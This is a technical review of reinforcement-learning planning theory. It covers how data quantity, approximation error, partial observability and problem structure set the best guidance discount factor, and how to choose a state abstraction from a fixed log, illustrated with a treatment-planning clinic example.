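With 100,000 samples per pair, or two million recorded transitions in total, the bound is smallest near γ = 0.967, an effective horizon of about 30 steps instead of 100. Even there, it guarantees only that the loss is at most 85 out of a possible 100. A planner that ignored the transition data and used γ = 0 would have a bound of about 99. The smallest bound is at γ = 0 for fewer than about 110 samples per pair, and at the evaluation discount factor for more than roughly 1.1 million.

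*POMRL* (Khetarpal, Vernade and colleagues, 2022) states Theorem 2 with an extra factor of γ in the estimation term. The term is then zero at γ = 0, as it should be, because a planner that knows the rewards and considers only the immediate ones doesn't use the transition estimates. With 1,000 or more samples, the extra factor changes the best γ by at most 0.05.

The theorem explains why less data should favour a shorter horizon, but not how much reward is at stake or which γ to use. In *On Shallow Planning Under Partial Observability*, Lefebvre and Durand (2025) argue that the bound is loose because it ignores the structure of the environment.

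### Experiments on random environments

To test whether the effect occurs at realistic sample sizes, Jiang and colleagues generated 1,000 random Markov decision processes, each with ten states and two actions. Each action in each state could lead to five of the ten states, with random probabilities. Average rewards were random numbers between 0 and 1, and the evaluation discount factor was 0.99.

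For each environment they generated 1,000 datasets at each of four sizes: 5, 10, 20 and 50 trajectories, where a trajectory is ten steps of random actions from a random starting state. The smallest datasets averaged 2.5 samples per state-action pair and the largest averaged 25. They estimated both rewards and transitions from the data. For pairs that never occurred, they assumed a reward of 0.5 and an equal chance of every next state. They then computed a policy with each of eleven guidance discount factors from 0 to 0.99. They averaged each policy's true loss over the states, whereas the theorems use the largest loss in any state.

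In the environment whose results were plotted, the loss was U-shaped. It was high at γ = 0, fell to a minimum at an intermediate value and rose again towards 0.99. With more data, the loss fell at every γ and the minimum moved to a higher γ. Across all 1,000 environments, the average best γ rose from a little over 0.4 to about 0.65 as the datasets grew. Even 0.65 gives an effective horizon of only about three steps, compared with 100 for the γ of 0.99 used in the evaluation. The best γ rose with the amount of data in almost every individual environment, not just on average.

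These results show how loose the bound in Theorem 2 is. For 2.5 to 25 samples per pair, the bound is smallest at γ = 0, where it is close to 100. In the plotted environment, the losses were no more than about 5, and the best planner did look ahead. In a related experiment with known rewards, the average values of the computed policies were mostly between 70 and 82, so a loss of a few points is only a few per cent of the total.

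That related experiment gives the most direct evidence of overfitting. Jiang and colleagues evaluated each policy both in the estimated model that produced it and in the true environment. As γ rose towards 0.99, policies kept improving in the estimated model, but in the true environment they improved at first and then got worse. Similarly, when a model class in supervised learning becomes too flexible, performance on the training data keeps rising while performance on new data falls.

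Two groups later reproduced the main result. Arumugam and colleagues found the same U-shaped curve and the same shift to the right with environments from the same distribution. Khetarpal and colleagues found both too, then kept the number of samples constant and made the estimated model more accurate by mixing in the average transition probabilities of the family from which the environment came. As they gave this correct prior knowledge more weight, the loss fell and the best γ rose. The loss and the best γ therefore seem to depend on the model's accuracy, and more data is only one way to improve it.

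If overfitting is the right explanation, other restrictions on the set of policies should help too. Arumugam and colleagues proved a version of the bound for any restricted set and tried two alternatives. The first was to plan for a policy that takes a random action some fraction of the time, which makes it harder to tailor the policy to errors in the model. An intermediate amount of randomness worked best, and the best amount fell as data increased. However, random actions also make the distant future less predictable, so this may just be another way to shorten the horizon, as they acknowledge.

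Their other test avoids that problem. It used Lunar Lander, a game in which a spacecraft has to touch down gently on a target. The researchers trained a neural network on 40,000 recorded episodes to predict the spacecraft's motion, then trained policies inside this learned model, varying only the size of the policy network. Larger networks kept doing better in the learned model, but beyond about 250 hidden units they did worse in the actual game. Because the discount factor stayed the same, this result supports the idea that a planner with too many policies to choose from exploits errors in its model.

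### Search depth in a larger problem

Ten states are few enough for exact planning. In larger problems, a program may have an accurate simulator but too many states to compute a full policy. Tree-search methods such as UCT instead simulate many trajectories from the current state, use the results to choose one action, and repeat the process from the next state. The only inaccuracy comes from the limited number of simulations, so this number corresponds to the amount of data, and the maximum trajectory length corresponds to the discount factor.

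Jiang and colleagues tested UCT on RockSample, a standard problem in which a robot with an unreliable sensor must work out which rocks are worth collecting. They ran it with 5,000, 20,000 and 100,000 simulated trajectories per decision and with search depths of up to 20 steps. They tuned UCT's exploration setting separately for each combination so that a poor setting would not distort the comparison. An intermediate depth earned the most reward at each number of trajectories, and the best depth rose with each increase in the number of trajectories.

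This extends the pattern to a problem far larger than the random environments, but it does not test the theorems, because they assume equal numbers of samples everywhere and UCT concentrates its simulations on promising actions. A deeper search also spreads a fixed number of simulations over many more possible futures, which could produce the same result without overfitting in the sense of Theorem 1.

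Planners that use neural networks as models still do best at an intermediate horizon. In *ProWorld* (2026), a planner working from images reached its goal in 66% of attempts when it looked three steps ahead, 78% at five steps and 60% at twenty. In *HaM-World* (2026), the best horizon was between 6 and 14 steps on all four tasks. At 20 steps, the return on three of them was 8.8% to 85.8% lower than at the system's usual six. Both papers varied the horizon of an already trained model, so the results don't show whether the best horizon depends on the amount of data.

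### Where the evidence is thin

The clearest experiments all use very small random environments in which a single action can lead to half of the states, so they are a poor guide to how much a shorter horizon helps elsewhere. A real problem may require a long chain of correct steps before any reward arrives, and a horizon of three steps could then miss the reward completely. However, the benefit does not depend on one source of error, since Marek Petrik and Bruno Scherrer showed in 2008 that a shorter horizon can also help when the model is wrong because of an approximation.

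The experiments also used the true environment to identify the best γ. When Jiang and colleagues compared fixed values of γ = 0.3, 0.6 and 0.99, none was best at every dataset size, but choosing γ by cross-validation on the data came close to the best of the three at each size.

For the clinic, the most serious gap is the assumption that every pair of state and action has n samples. Random actions in a ten-state environment come fairly close to this, but doctors' prescriptions do not. A designer could replace n with the smallest count in the log, but if some group never received one of the treatments, that count is zero and the bound is infinite. A single guidance discount factor is also poorly suited to uneven data, because it shortens the plan for every patient, including those for whom the log has thousands of examples and a long plan would be safe. Arumugam and colleagues suggest adapting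 the restriction to each part of the state space, with more elaborate plans where the model is more accurate, but they did not test this.

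## What determines how far ahead to plan?

The best guidance discount factor depends on the problem as well as rising with the amount of data. Two clinics with equally long logs may need different horizons, for example because one treats an illness in which this month's treatment hardly affects next month, or has a less reliable blood test. Several groups have looked for the properties of a problem that let a short plan sacrifice little or make a long one risky.

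### Errors in an approximate value function

One of the largest reported gains from a short horizon came from Tetris, where the player removes rows by filling them with falling pieces. Removing a row earns the same reward at any point in the game, so the natural discount factor is 1. In *Biasing Approximate Dynamic Programming with a Lower Discount Factor*, Petrik and Scherrer (2008) used approximate value iteration, which repeats the Bellman update but estimates values from a few features of the board, because Tetris has too many positions to store a value for each. With a discount factor of 1, the policies removed about 4,000 rows per game. With a factor between 0.84 and 0.88, an effective horizon of six to eight moves, they removed a little over 20,000. The best earlier results from similar methods were about 6,000.

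Petrik and Scherrer attribute the gain to approximation error. They split the planning loss into a part caused by the lower discount factor and a part caused by inaccurate values. Suppose each update misses its target by at most a fraction ε of the largest possible value. Then

planning loss ≤ (γ_eval − γ)Rmax / ((1−γ_eval)(1−γ)) + 2γεRmax / (1−γ)³.

Jiang and colleagues used the first term seven years later for planning with scarce data. With γ_eval = 0.9, ε = 0.01 and rewards up to 10, the bound at γ = 0.9 is 180, which is useless because no policy's return can exceed 100. Lowering γ to about 0.77 reduces the bound to 69. With the same γ_eval, some γ below 0.9 gives a better bound even when ε is only 0.002.

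Petrik and Scherrer then showed that this explanation is incomplete. In any fixed problem, the true approximation error grows no faster than 1/(1−γ), so the cubed term greatly overestimates it near γ = 1. Lowering γ may therefore improve the bound without improving the policy.

Their second explanation is that rewards in Tetris are sparse. The board is ten squares wide and each piece has four squares, so it takes 2.5 moves on average to remove a row, while the value function has an error at every move. Shortening the horizon therefore removes more error than reward. But the bound they derive from this idea is still weak. At an evaluation discount factor of 0.99, it predicts a gain from lowering γ by 0.1 only if the approximation error is at least about 40 points, which is roughly the total value of a player who removes a row every 2.5 moves. The argument explains why a shorter horizon helps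 in Tetris, but not why the improvement is fivefold.

The distance to a reward also matters, separately from whether rewards are less frequent than errors. If the first reward were 50 moves away, a planner with γ = 0.86 would give it a weight of about 0.0005, so small errors along the way could easily outweigh it.

### How much the state and the action matter

Jiang, Singh and Tewari (2016), in *On Structural Properties of MDPs that Bound Loss Due to Shallow Planning*, removed model error from the question. They assumed an accurate model and asked how much a planner loses by looking less far ahead than the evaluation requires. One of their bounds uses two properties of the problem:

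- The value-function variation, κ, is the largest difference in value between any two states under the policy that is optimal at γ.
- The action variation, δ, is the largest L1 distance between the next-state probabilities of two actions in the same state. It lies between 0 and 2.

The bound is

planning loss ≤ (δ/2) κ (γ_eval − γ) / ( (1−γ_eval)(1 − γ_eval(1−δ/2)) ).

In the original clinic example, a planner with γ = 0.5 values a stable patient at 12 and an unwell one at 8, so κ is 4. The gentle treatment leaves an unwell patient unwell and the intensive one gives an even chance of recovery, so δ is 1. For γ_eval = 0.9, the bound that uses κ and δ is 14.5, close to the actual loss of 10.9, while the bound that ignores structure is 80. The two bounds are equal in the worst case, where δ is 2 and κ is as large as the rewards allow.

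If κ is small, being in a bad state reduces future reward only slightly. If δ is zero, the agent's actions don't affect the future, so a planner with γ = 0 loses nothing. Lefebvre and Durand give the example of a recommender system whose present suggestions don't affect how users respond to later ones. Its designer can treat each suggestion as a separate decision, which makes the problem a contextual bandit. A designer can't compute κ and δ without the true model, but may know roughly how large they are. For instance, doctors usually know whether a treatment has lasting effects.

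### The Blackwell discount factor and the search horizon

The bound above grows without limit as γ_eval approaches 1, but the clinic's loss need not. The value of the intensive policy minus that of the gentle one, for an unwell patient, is

(4γ − 3) / ( (1−γ)(1−γ/2) ),

which is positive for every γ above 0.75. A planner with γ = 0.8 therefore finds the best policy even if the clinic evaluates with 0.99 or 0.999.

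David Blackwell proved in 1962 that every finite decision process has a policy that is optimal for all discount factors close enough to 1. *Reducing Blackwell and Average Optimality to Discounted MDPs* (Grand-Clément and Petrik, 2023) defines the Blackwell discount factor as a threshold above which every policy that is optimal at the planner's discount factor γ has this property.

The threshold always exists in a finite problem. The difference in value between two policies is a ratio of two polynomials in γ, as in the clinic, so it is either zero everywhere or changes sign only finitely often. Because there are finitely many policies and states, the last change of sign occurs at some γ below 1. Grand-Clément and Petrik also use the minimum distance between the roots of a polynomial to derive an upper bound on the threshold for any problem with rational rewards and probabilities. Lefebvre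 and Durand suspect that properties such as κ and δ could give a much tighter bound.

A few states can raise the threshold. If the clinic plans separately for the two kidney groups, the intensive treatment becomes the better choice above γ = 0.625 for patients with good kidney function, who recover with probability 0.9, but only above γ = 0.9375 for those with poor kidney function, who recover with probability 0.1. The Blackwell discount factor of the whole problem is then 0.9375, a horizon of 16 visits, even if only one patient in a thousand has poor kidney function. A clinic that evaluates treatments with γ = 0.9 should not plan with a γ above this threshold, because it would give patients with poor kidney function the wrong treatment. The threshold is useful mainly to designers who care about the long run and have no natural discount factor.

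*Bridging Reinforcement Learning Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon* (Laidlaw, Russell and Dragan, 2023) defines an "effective horizon" that measures how hard an environment is for a learner that explores at random. This report calls it the search horizon to distinguish it from the effective horizon 1/(1−γ). It is based on an algorithm that tries every sequence of k actions, follows each with m runs of random actions, and picks the sequence with the best average result. With A actions this takes Aᵏ × m runs, or Aᴴ if H = k + log_A m. The search horizon is the smallest H at which the algorithm reliably finds the optimal policy.

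To test the idea, they built complete tables of states and transitions for 155 deterministic environments, most of them versions of Atari and other video games. In 104 of them, an agent could act optimally by always choosing the action with the best average result when followed by random play. PPO, a widely used deep learning algorithm, found an optimal policy within five million steps in 80 of these 104 environments, but in only 15 of the other 51. Bounds based on the search horizon were also better than earlier bounds at predicting how much data PPO needed.

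A problem can have a low Blackwell discount factor and a long search horizon, or the reverse. Suppose an agent must make 50 correct choices between two actions to earn a reward of 1, and any mistake ends the episode with no reward. The best policy is the same for every γ above 0, so the Blackwell discount factor is 0. But random play finds the reward only about once in 2⁵⁰ attempts, and the search horizon is about 50. Now suppose the first action determines whether the agent gets a reward of 1 immediately or 2 after 100 steps, whatever it does in between. One step of search is enough to find the better choice, but a planner needs γ above 0.993, an effective horizon of about 145 steps, to prefer the larger reward.

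The first of these examples also shows that the Blackwell discount factor can be too low for planning from limited data. Suppose noisy data make a wrong first action look as if it earns 0.01. A planner with γ = 0.5 takes that action because it values the distant reward at less than 10⁻¹⁴. A planner with γ = 0.99 values the same reward at 0.61, so it avoids the mistake. Lefebvre and Durand (2025), in *Optimal discounting for offline Input-Driven MDP*, write that with limited data any discount factor above the Blackwell discount factor only adds variance, but in this example a higher one also prevents an error.

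### Partial observability

A doctor rarely knows a patient's true state and has to infer it from tests and symptoms. In *On Shallow Planning Under Partial Observability*, Lefebvre and Durand argue that such uncertainty favours shorter horizons. They first bound the planning loss with an estimated model. Let γ_B be the Blackwell discount factor, which they also use for evaluation. Then

planning loss ≤ κ (γ_B − γ)/(1−γ_B) × [ g(δ₁) + g(δ₂) ] + ε_M (1−γ)/(1−γ_B),

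where g(δ) = (δ/2) / (1 − γ_B(1−δ/2)).

Both δ₁ and δ₂ are action variations restricted to states where two policies disagree. For δ₁, the two policies are the best short-horizon policy and the best long-horizon policy, and for δ₂, they are the short-horizon policies computed from the true model and from the estimated model. ε_M is the value lost at γ because of the estimated model. As the model improves, δ₂ and ε_M shrink to zero.

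If κ is small, a short horizon loses less value, and part of the loss from model error is also smaller. The last term favours short horizons less because its multiplier rises as γ falls. With γ_B = 0.99, the multiplier is 1 at γ = 0.99 and 50 at γ = 0.5, so a shorter horizon reduces this term only if ε_M falls faster than the multiplier grows. The bound is tighter than the 2015 one when ε_M is small enough.

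Partial observability enters through κ and δ. An agent that cannot see the state has a belief, which is a probability for each possible state given what it has observed. Its estimates are averages over states, and averages differ less than the states themselves. Lefebvre and Durand prove that δ can only fall, and that the new κ is at most

(half the largest L1 distance between two beliefs) × (κ + Δ),

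where Δ is the largest difference in value, in the true states, between the agent's policy and the policy of an agent that sees them. Suppose a blood test leaves the doctor 80% sure that a patient is unwell after one result and 80% sure that the patient is stable after the other. The L1 distance is 1.2, and if Δ were zero the bound on κ would fall from 4 to 2.4. If the two results identified the states with certainty, the distance would be 2 and the bound would not fall at all. The researchers note that it often is 2.

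They then generated 10,000 random environments with ten states and merged the states into eight, six, four, two or one observation. The Blackwell discount factor tended to be lower with fewer observations, and with a single observation γ = 0 was already optimal. Optimal here means as good as the best policy available to an agent with the same observations, so the result does not mean that the agent did better with less information. An agent with only one observation cannot tell the states apart, so it cannot use a plan that depends on the state.

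In a second experiment, they trained PPO to balance a pole on a moving cart, using five discount factors from 0 to 0.98 and three levels of sensor noise. With perfect sensors, the longest horizon (0.98) gave the highest reward. With moderate noise, a shorter horizon could do better, and with heavy noise the agents learned nothing at any horizon. PPO does not plan with an estimated model, so this result supports the general claim more than it supports the bound.

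*Improving Offline Value-Function Approximations for POMDPs by Reducing Discount Factors* reports that, on benchmark problems with hidden states, a lower discount factor also significantly improved the performance of planners that save memory by computing values for states instead of beliefs. One such method, QMDP, acts as if all uncertainty about the state will disappear after the next step, so its long plans rely on information the agent will not have.

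### Forces outside the agent's control

Some parts of a problem are hard to predict and also beyond the agent's influence. A hospital that allocates beds during a pandemic can see how many patients arrive, but cannot control the number. In their paper on input-driven problems, Lefebvre and Durand call such quantities inputs and separate them from the states that actions affect. They assume that the planner knows the rewards and the state transitions exactly and has an inaccurate model only of the inputs. Their bound is

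planning loss ≤ (γ_B − γ)Rmax / ((1−γ_B)(1−γ)) + (γ/(1−γ)) × E × D.

E is the largest L1 error in the predicted probabilities of the next input. D measures how much the inputs matter by adding the differences in reward and in later events between the two most different inputs. The second term is zero if the planner uses only the immediate reward or predicts the inputs perfectly, or if the inputs have no effect.

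Small random environments with states arranged in a ring behaved as the bound predicts. The best γ was lower when the inputs had more influence on the outcome and higher when the input model was more accurate.

A version of the pole-balancing task showed how much the best horizon can vary within one problem. The cart earned a reward of 0.5 per step in a safe central zone and 1.25 in a high-reward zone to the left or right, and lost 0.25 elsewhere. From some starting inputs the high-reward zone never moved, and from others it switched sides with probability 0.9 at each step. The planner's model kept the zone fixed. When this was correct, agents trained with a high discount factor earned more because they gave up some immediate reward to reach the zone. But planning far ahead could be disastrous when the zone switched sides.

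Ideally, the designer would therefore set a separate discount factor for each input. Lefebvre and Durand prove that similar inputs have similar best discount factors, but they assume that the planning loss is a strongly convex function of γ, meaning that it curves upwards everywhere by at least a fixed amount. This assumption cannot hold for a single estimated model with finitely many states, because the planner's policy changes only at certain values of γ, so the loss is a step function. In the clinic with a perfect model, the loss is 10.9 below γ = 0.75 and zero above. The assumption is more plausible for a loss averaged over many datasets.

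### Other ways to get the same protection

Some alternatives to lowering the discount factor have a similar effect, and a few can achieve it without shortening the planning horizon where the model is accurate.

The closest is an explicit penalty on complexity, which statisticians call regularisation. Amit, Meir and Ciosek (2020), in *Discount Factor as a Regularizer in Reinforcement Learning*, proved that for two standard algorithms, temporal-difference learning and expected SARSA, lowering the discount factor is equivalent to adding a penalty to the quantity that the algorithm minimizes. Both algorithms move the estimated value of a state towards a target, and the target with the lower discount factor can be rewritten as

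r + γV(s′) = r + γ_eval V(s′) − (γ_eval − γ)V(s′).

The last term pulls every target towards zero in proportion to the next state's estimated value. They argue that, for a fixed policy, this works best when the environment mixes fast, so that the starting state soon stops mattering, and when the agent visits all states about equally often. Few logs cover the states that evenly. In 2024, Sarah Rathnam and colleagues proposed keeping one horizon for the whole problem and regularising the estimated transitions for each state-action pair according to how uncertain they are.

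Arumugam and colleagues suspected that planning for a partly random policy was just another way to shorten the horizon, and the algebra supports them. If a fraction η of the actions is random, they show that the value lost is at most

ηRmax / ( (1−γ_eval)(1−γ_eval(1−η)) ).

With a guidance discount factor of γ_eval(1−η), the bound on the loss from a short horizon is γ_eval times the bound on the loss from acting randomly with probability η. When γ_eval = 0.99, acting randomly 10% of the time corresponds to γ ≈ 0.89. This fits their experiments, in which the curves for the two methods were almost mirror images. However, their bound on estimation error keeps the full horizon and falls only because there are fewer policies to choose from, so it predicts much less protection than they found in the experiments.

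Pessimism is the usual safeguard in offline learning, where the agent has only a log of past data. A pessimistic planner assumes that actions with little support in the data turn out badly. Hao Hu, Yiqin Yang and colleagues argued in *On the Role of Discount Factor in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2022) that a lower discount factor is a form of pessimism. Planning with a discount factor of 0.5 instead of 0.9 is equivalent to keeping 0.9 but assuming a 44% chance each month that all further rewards stop. In their experiments, a lower discount factor helped existing offline methods when data were scarce. It also helped when data were plentiful but the algorithm had no other safeguard.

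But this imaginary risk is the same after every action, so it cannot steer the planner away from a particular treatment that the doctors never tried. A pessimistic planner can avoid that treatment for the patients concerned and still plan ten visits ahead for everyone else.

The remaining option is to vary the horizon from state to state. *Learning to Combat Compounding-Error in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Xiao, Wu and colleagues, 2019) treats the model's error in predicting the next state as a reward. An ordinary value-learning algorithm can then estimate how much error will build up over the next h steps from any state. The method averages value estimates from several horizons, giving less weight to those with more expected error.

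The researchers tested the method in a maze of four rooms with a model that was correct in three rooms and random in the fourth. The method learned to ignore the model in the fourth room and to look further ahead in the others. It learned faster than an algorithm without a model, while a version with a fixed horizon of five steps failed to converge. But when the agent had to learn its model, the plain method gave no improvement because the error estimates lagged behind the changing model. It beat the alternatives only after the researchers trained the model on the half of each batch with the smallest estimated errors. With a fixed log of data, the model would stop changing, but any gaps in the log would remain.

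### Are long horizons inherently harder?

All these bounds get worse as the horizon grows, which suggests that problems with longer horizons need more data. In 2018 Nan Jiang and Alekh Agarwal conjectured that this is unavoidable. They proposed scaling rewards so that the total over an episode is at most 1, and counting the episodes an agent needs to come within a given distance of the best total. All upper bounds on this number known at the time grew as a power of the episode's length.

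Ruosong Wang, Simon Du and colleagues refuted the conjecture in 2020, in *Is Long Horizon Reinforcement Learning More Difficult Than Short Horizon Reinforcement Learning?* They proved that the required number of episodes grows only with the logarithm of the length. Their algorithm evaluates a huge set of policies and is impractical to run. A year later Zihan Zhang, Xiangyang Ji and Simon Du gave an efficient algorithm. Over K episodes its regret, the total reward lost while learning, is at most about

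√(|S||A|K) + |S|²|A|,

apart from logarithms. The first term matches what is unavoidable even when every episode lasts a single step.

These results are compatible with the cubic dependence on the horizon in the earlier formula for a generative model. They count episodes, whereas that formula counts single transitions. If ε is a fixed fraction of the largest possible value, the number of transitions required grows only in proportion to the horizon. The number of transitions in each episode grows in the same proportion, so the number of episodes need not grow.

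When the designer judges a policy by its average reward per step, without a discount factor, the amount of data needed depends on the diameter D rather than on a horizon. D is the longest average time it takes to get from one state to another by the best route. The optimal number of samples is about |S||A|D/ε².

A long horizon does not by itself make learning hard if the states fit in a table, the transition probabilities stay the same throughout an episode and the agent can explore. A clinic with only a fixed log cannot explore, and it may have too little data for any such guarantee to apply. If so, a shorter horizon can still produce a better policy.

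Large problems that need neural networks also fall outside these theorems. In *Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable* (2025), Seohong Park and colleagues tested offline algorithms on difficult simulated robotics tasks, with datasets of up to a billion transitions. Several standard algorithms stopped improving far below the best possible performance, however much data they received. Methods that reduced the horizon kept improving for longer. The researchers attribute the plateau to errors that build up as an algorithm repeatedly updates one estimate from another, which resembles Petrik and Scherrer's explanation for Tetris. A shortage of data is an unlikely cause with datasets this large.

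Park and colleagues mostly shortened the horizon without ignoring later rewards. One of their methods, n-step returns, adds up n recorded rewards before relying on an estimated value. With n = 10, information from 100 steps away passes through ten estimates instead of 100. Another method divides the task between a policy that sets intermediate goals and one that reaches them. Both methods avoid the main drawback of a low discount factor, but n-step returns introduce a different error with logged data. The recorded rewards resulted from the behaviour policy's actions, and a better policy might have acted differently after the first step.

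## How coarse should the state representation be, and can the data decide?

A shorter horizon limits the harm from a poor model, while a coarser state representation can improve the model itself. How much detail the designer can safely leave out depends on what the merged states have in common.

### What merged states must share

Li, Walsh and Littman (2006), in *Towards a Unified Theory of State Abstraction for MDPs*, classified existing rules for merging states by what the merged states must share, which gave five types. Walsh, Li and Littman, in *Transferring State Abstractions Between MDPs*, restate the main results, listed here from the strictest type to the loosest.

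| What the merged states share | Planning with the merged model | Q-learning on the merged states |
|---|---|---|
| Rewards and the probability of moving to each group | finds an optimal policy | converges to an optimal policy |
| The value of every action under every policy | finds an optimal policy | converges to an optimal policy |
| The value of every action under the optimal policy (Q\*) | finds an optimal policy | converges to an optimal policy |
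| The best action and its value | finds an optimal policy | may not converge, but the actions it rates highest are optimal |
| The best action only | can find a worse policy | can converge to a worse policy |

The less an abstraction has to preserve, the more states it can merge. Walsh and colleagues describe an agent that crosses a grid and can also change a colour or a counter, both of which reduce its reward and achieve nothing. The penalty for changing the colour depends on the current colour. With ten colours and ten counter values, there are 100 states for each square. An abstraction that preserves Q\* can ignore the counter but must keep the colour, because the colour affects the value of a bad action, leaving ten states per square. An abstraction that preserves only the best action and its value can ignore both, leaving one state per square. If it preserves only the best action, it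 can also ignore the agent's row, but the planner then computes a worse policy.

*State Abstraction Discovery from Irrelevant State Variables* (Jong and Stone, 2005) gives a small example of how this last kind of merging fails. In a simplified version, the agent chooses between actions A and B twice. At the start, A earns nothing and leads to a good state, while B earns 1 and leads to a poor state. In the good state, both actions earn 3. In the poor state, A earns nothing and B earns 1.

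B is a best action in both of the later states, so the condition allows the learner to merge them. Once they are merged, A and B lead from the start to the same state, and B earns one point more on the way. Q-learning therefore settles on B for a total of 2, although choosing A first would earn 3. More data does not help. The two later states have the same best action but different values, and the first decision depends on that difference.

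The values that a learner assigns to merged states also depend on how often each original state occurs. In 1994 Singh and Jaakkola proved that Q-learning on merged states converges to the solution of a decision process whose probabilities and rewards are averages weighted by these frequencies. A model estimated from a log depends on them too. In the clinic's case, intensive treatment gives patients with good kidney function a 0.9 chance of recovery and those with poor kidney function a 0.1 chance. If the clinic merges the two groups, the estimated chance is 0.5 only if both received the treatment equally often. If 90% of the treated patients had good kidney function, the estimate is 0.82, which is even further from the true 0.1 for patients with poor kidney function. An abstraction that is adequate for one clinic's log can therefore be harmful when applied to another's.

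States in real problems rarely match exactly. Abel, Hershkowitz and Littman (2017), in *Near Optimal Behavior via Approximate State Abstraction*, studied four types of approximate abstraction and showed that planning with them can still lead to near-optimal behaviour. For instance, if the optimal action values of merged states differ by at most ε, then by the contraction argument the planning loss with unlimited data is at most 2ε/(1−γ)², or 200ε at γ = 0.9. *Selecting Decision-Relevant Concepts in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses the same condition to choose the concepts that describe an agent's state, since an agent that sees only those concepts merges all states that share a description.

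### Weighing detail against data

With a finite log, the designer also has to consider estimation error. In their paper on abstractions, Jiang and colleagues prove that with probability at least 1−δ,

planning loss ≤ 2/(1−γ)² × (Appr + Estm),

where

Appr = ε_R + γRmax ε_T / (2(1−γ)),

Estm = (Rmax/(1−γ)) √( ln(2K|A|/δ) / (2n) ).

Appr, the approximation error, depends on ε_R and ε_T. ε_R is the largest difference between the reward for an action in an original state and the average reward for that action in the corresponding merged state. ε_T is the largest L1 difference between the true probabilities of moving to each merged state and the merged model's probabilities. Estm, the estimation error, depends on K, the number of merged states, and n, the number of records for the pair of merged state and action that has the fewest. Merging lowers Estm mainly by raising n, because K is inside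 a logarithm.

Suppose an expert offers two abstractions for a problem with γ = 0.9, rewards between 0 and 1, and two actions. The coarse one has 10 states, a reward error of 0.05 and a transition error of 0.02. The fine one has 1,000 states and no approximation error. For the coarse abstraction,

Appr = 0.05 + 0.9 × 0.02 / 0.2 = 0.14,

so its bound can never fall below 200 × 0.14 = 28. If the log covers all pairs equally and δ = 0.05, the bounds are as follows.

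| Recorded transitions | Bound for the coarse abstraction | Bound for the fine abstraction |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 79.7 | 672 |
| 1 million | 44.4 | 213 |
| 10 million | 33.2 | 67.2 |
| 49 million | 30.3 | 30.3 |
| 100 million | 29.6 | 21.3 |
| 1 billion | 28.5 | 6.7 |

The fine abstraction has the smaller bound only beyond about 49 million transitions, or roughly 24,500 for each of its 2,000 state-action pairs. At that point, both bounds are about three times the largest possible value of 10. The fine abstraction's bound falls below 10 after about 450 million transitions, and the coarse abstraction's never does. The bounds can rank the two abstractions, but a bound above 10 gives no information about how well a policy will perform.

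The ranking is also uncertain. The estimation part of the bound grows with the cube of the effective horizon, whereas the sharper analysis of certainty equivalence by Agarwal and colleagues gives a power of 3/2. At γ = 0.9 the two differ by a factor of about 32, before constants and logarithms, so the fine abstraction may become the better choice much earlier than 49 million transitions. But the approximation part is also a worst case, and the coarse abstraction will remain the better choice for longer if its errors never change a decision.

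The crossing point depends much less on the horizon than the bounds do, because both bounds contain the factor 2/(1−γ)². At γ = 0.99, it moves from 49 million transitions to about 89 million, even though each bound becomes at least hundreds of times larger. The crossing point is far more sensitive to the quality of the coarse abstraction. Halving Appr would quadruple the data needed to reach it.

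### A test that does not require knowing the errors

A designer cannot make this comparison in practice, because estimating ε_R and ε_T from the log would require a good model of the original states, and a designer who had one would not need to merge anything. Jiang and colleagues found a way around this for two abstractions when the finer one only splits groups of the coarser one, for example by adding a feature. Their algorithm, ComparePair, has four steps:

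1. Estimate a model from the log with the coarse abstraction, and solve it for its optimal action values Q.
2. Give every fine state the values of the coarse group it belongs to.
3. For each pair of fine state and action, take its records in the log and average the recorded reward plus γ times the highest value in Q for the recorded next state. This is one Bellman update in the fine model.
4. Find the largest change that this update makes to Q. If it is at least twice the fine abstraction's Estm, calculated with δ/3 in place of δ, choose the fine abstraction. Otherwise choose the coarse one.

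If all the action values were the same under the fine and coarse models, any change from the update would come from chance variation in the data, which the threshold allows for.

At the clinic, the coarse abstraction distinguishes only stable and unwell patients, and the fine one adds good or poor kidney function. Suppose the log has equal numbers of each kind of patient under each treatment. The coarse model values a stable patient at 60 and an unwell one at 50.9. For unwell patients on intensive treatment, the fine update gives

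good kidney function: 1 + 0.9 × (0.9 × 60 + 0.1 × 50.9) ≈ 54.2,

poor kidney function: 1 + 0.9 × (0.1 × 60 + 0.9 × 50.9) ≈ 47.6.

The largest change is about 3.3 points. With δ = 0.05 the threshold is about 371/√n, so ComparePair keeps the two groups merged until each of the eight pairs of fine state and treatment has roughly 12,800 records.

This threshold is very conservative. With only 20 treated patients in each group, about 18 would recover in one and 2 in the other, a difference any doctor would notice. The threshold is so high because it uses Hoeffding's inequality with the full range of possible values, 0 to 100, although the values that matter here are 50.9 and 60.

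ComparePair avoids estimating the quality of either abstraction because its choice depends only on the difference between them. If the fine abstraction is perfect, the change in step 4 directly measures the coarse one's error. If both are imperfect, the fine model is still a usable reference point, because each of its groups lies inside a coarse group. For any action values Q, let B be the true Bellman update, and let B_f and B_c be the updates in the fine and coarse models with unlimited data. Jiang and colleagues prove that

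‖BQ − B_cQ‖ ≤ ‖BQ − B_fQ‖ + ‖B_fQ − B_cQ‖ ≤ 3 ‖BQ − B_cQ‖.

They describe the three models as lying roughly on a line. We can't use the log to estimate the difference between the fine and coarse models' distances from the truth, but we can use it to estimate the distance between the two models, which is then a reasonable substitute.

The substitute can fail in one direction, by making the fine abstraction look better than it is. If the coarse abstraction merges all states into one, for example, Q is the same in every state, so errors in the fine model's transition probabilities have no effect on the update. The proof shows that this is harmless. If the coarse abstraction is the better one, its Q must be close to Q\*, which limits how much error can stay hidden. If the fine one is better, the mistake favours the right choice.

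### What the guarantee is worth

The earlier oracle inequality for two abstractions applies to ComparePair. ComparePair selects an abstraction whose planning loss is within a factor of order 1/(1−γ) of the better of the two bounds, or about 21 at γ = 0.9. The proof has two cases. If ComparePair chooses the coarse abstraction, the change was below the threshold, so the coarse values nearly satisfy the fine model's equations, and their error cannot be much larger than the fine abstraction's own error plus the noise. If it chooses the fine abstraction, the change was too large to be noise, so the coarse abstraction must have a substantial approximation error, which the proof uses to bound the loss from choosing the fine one.

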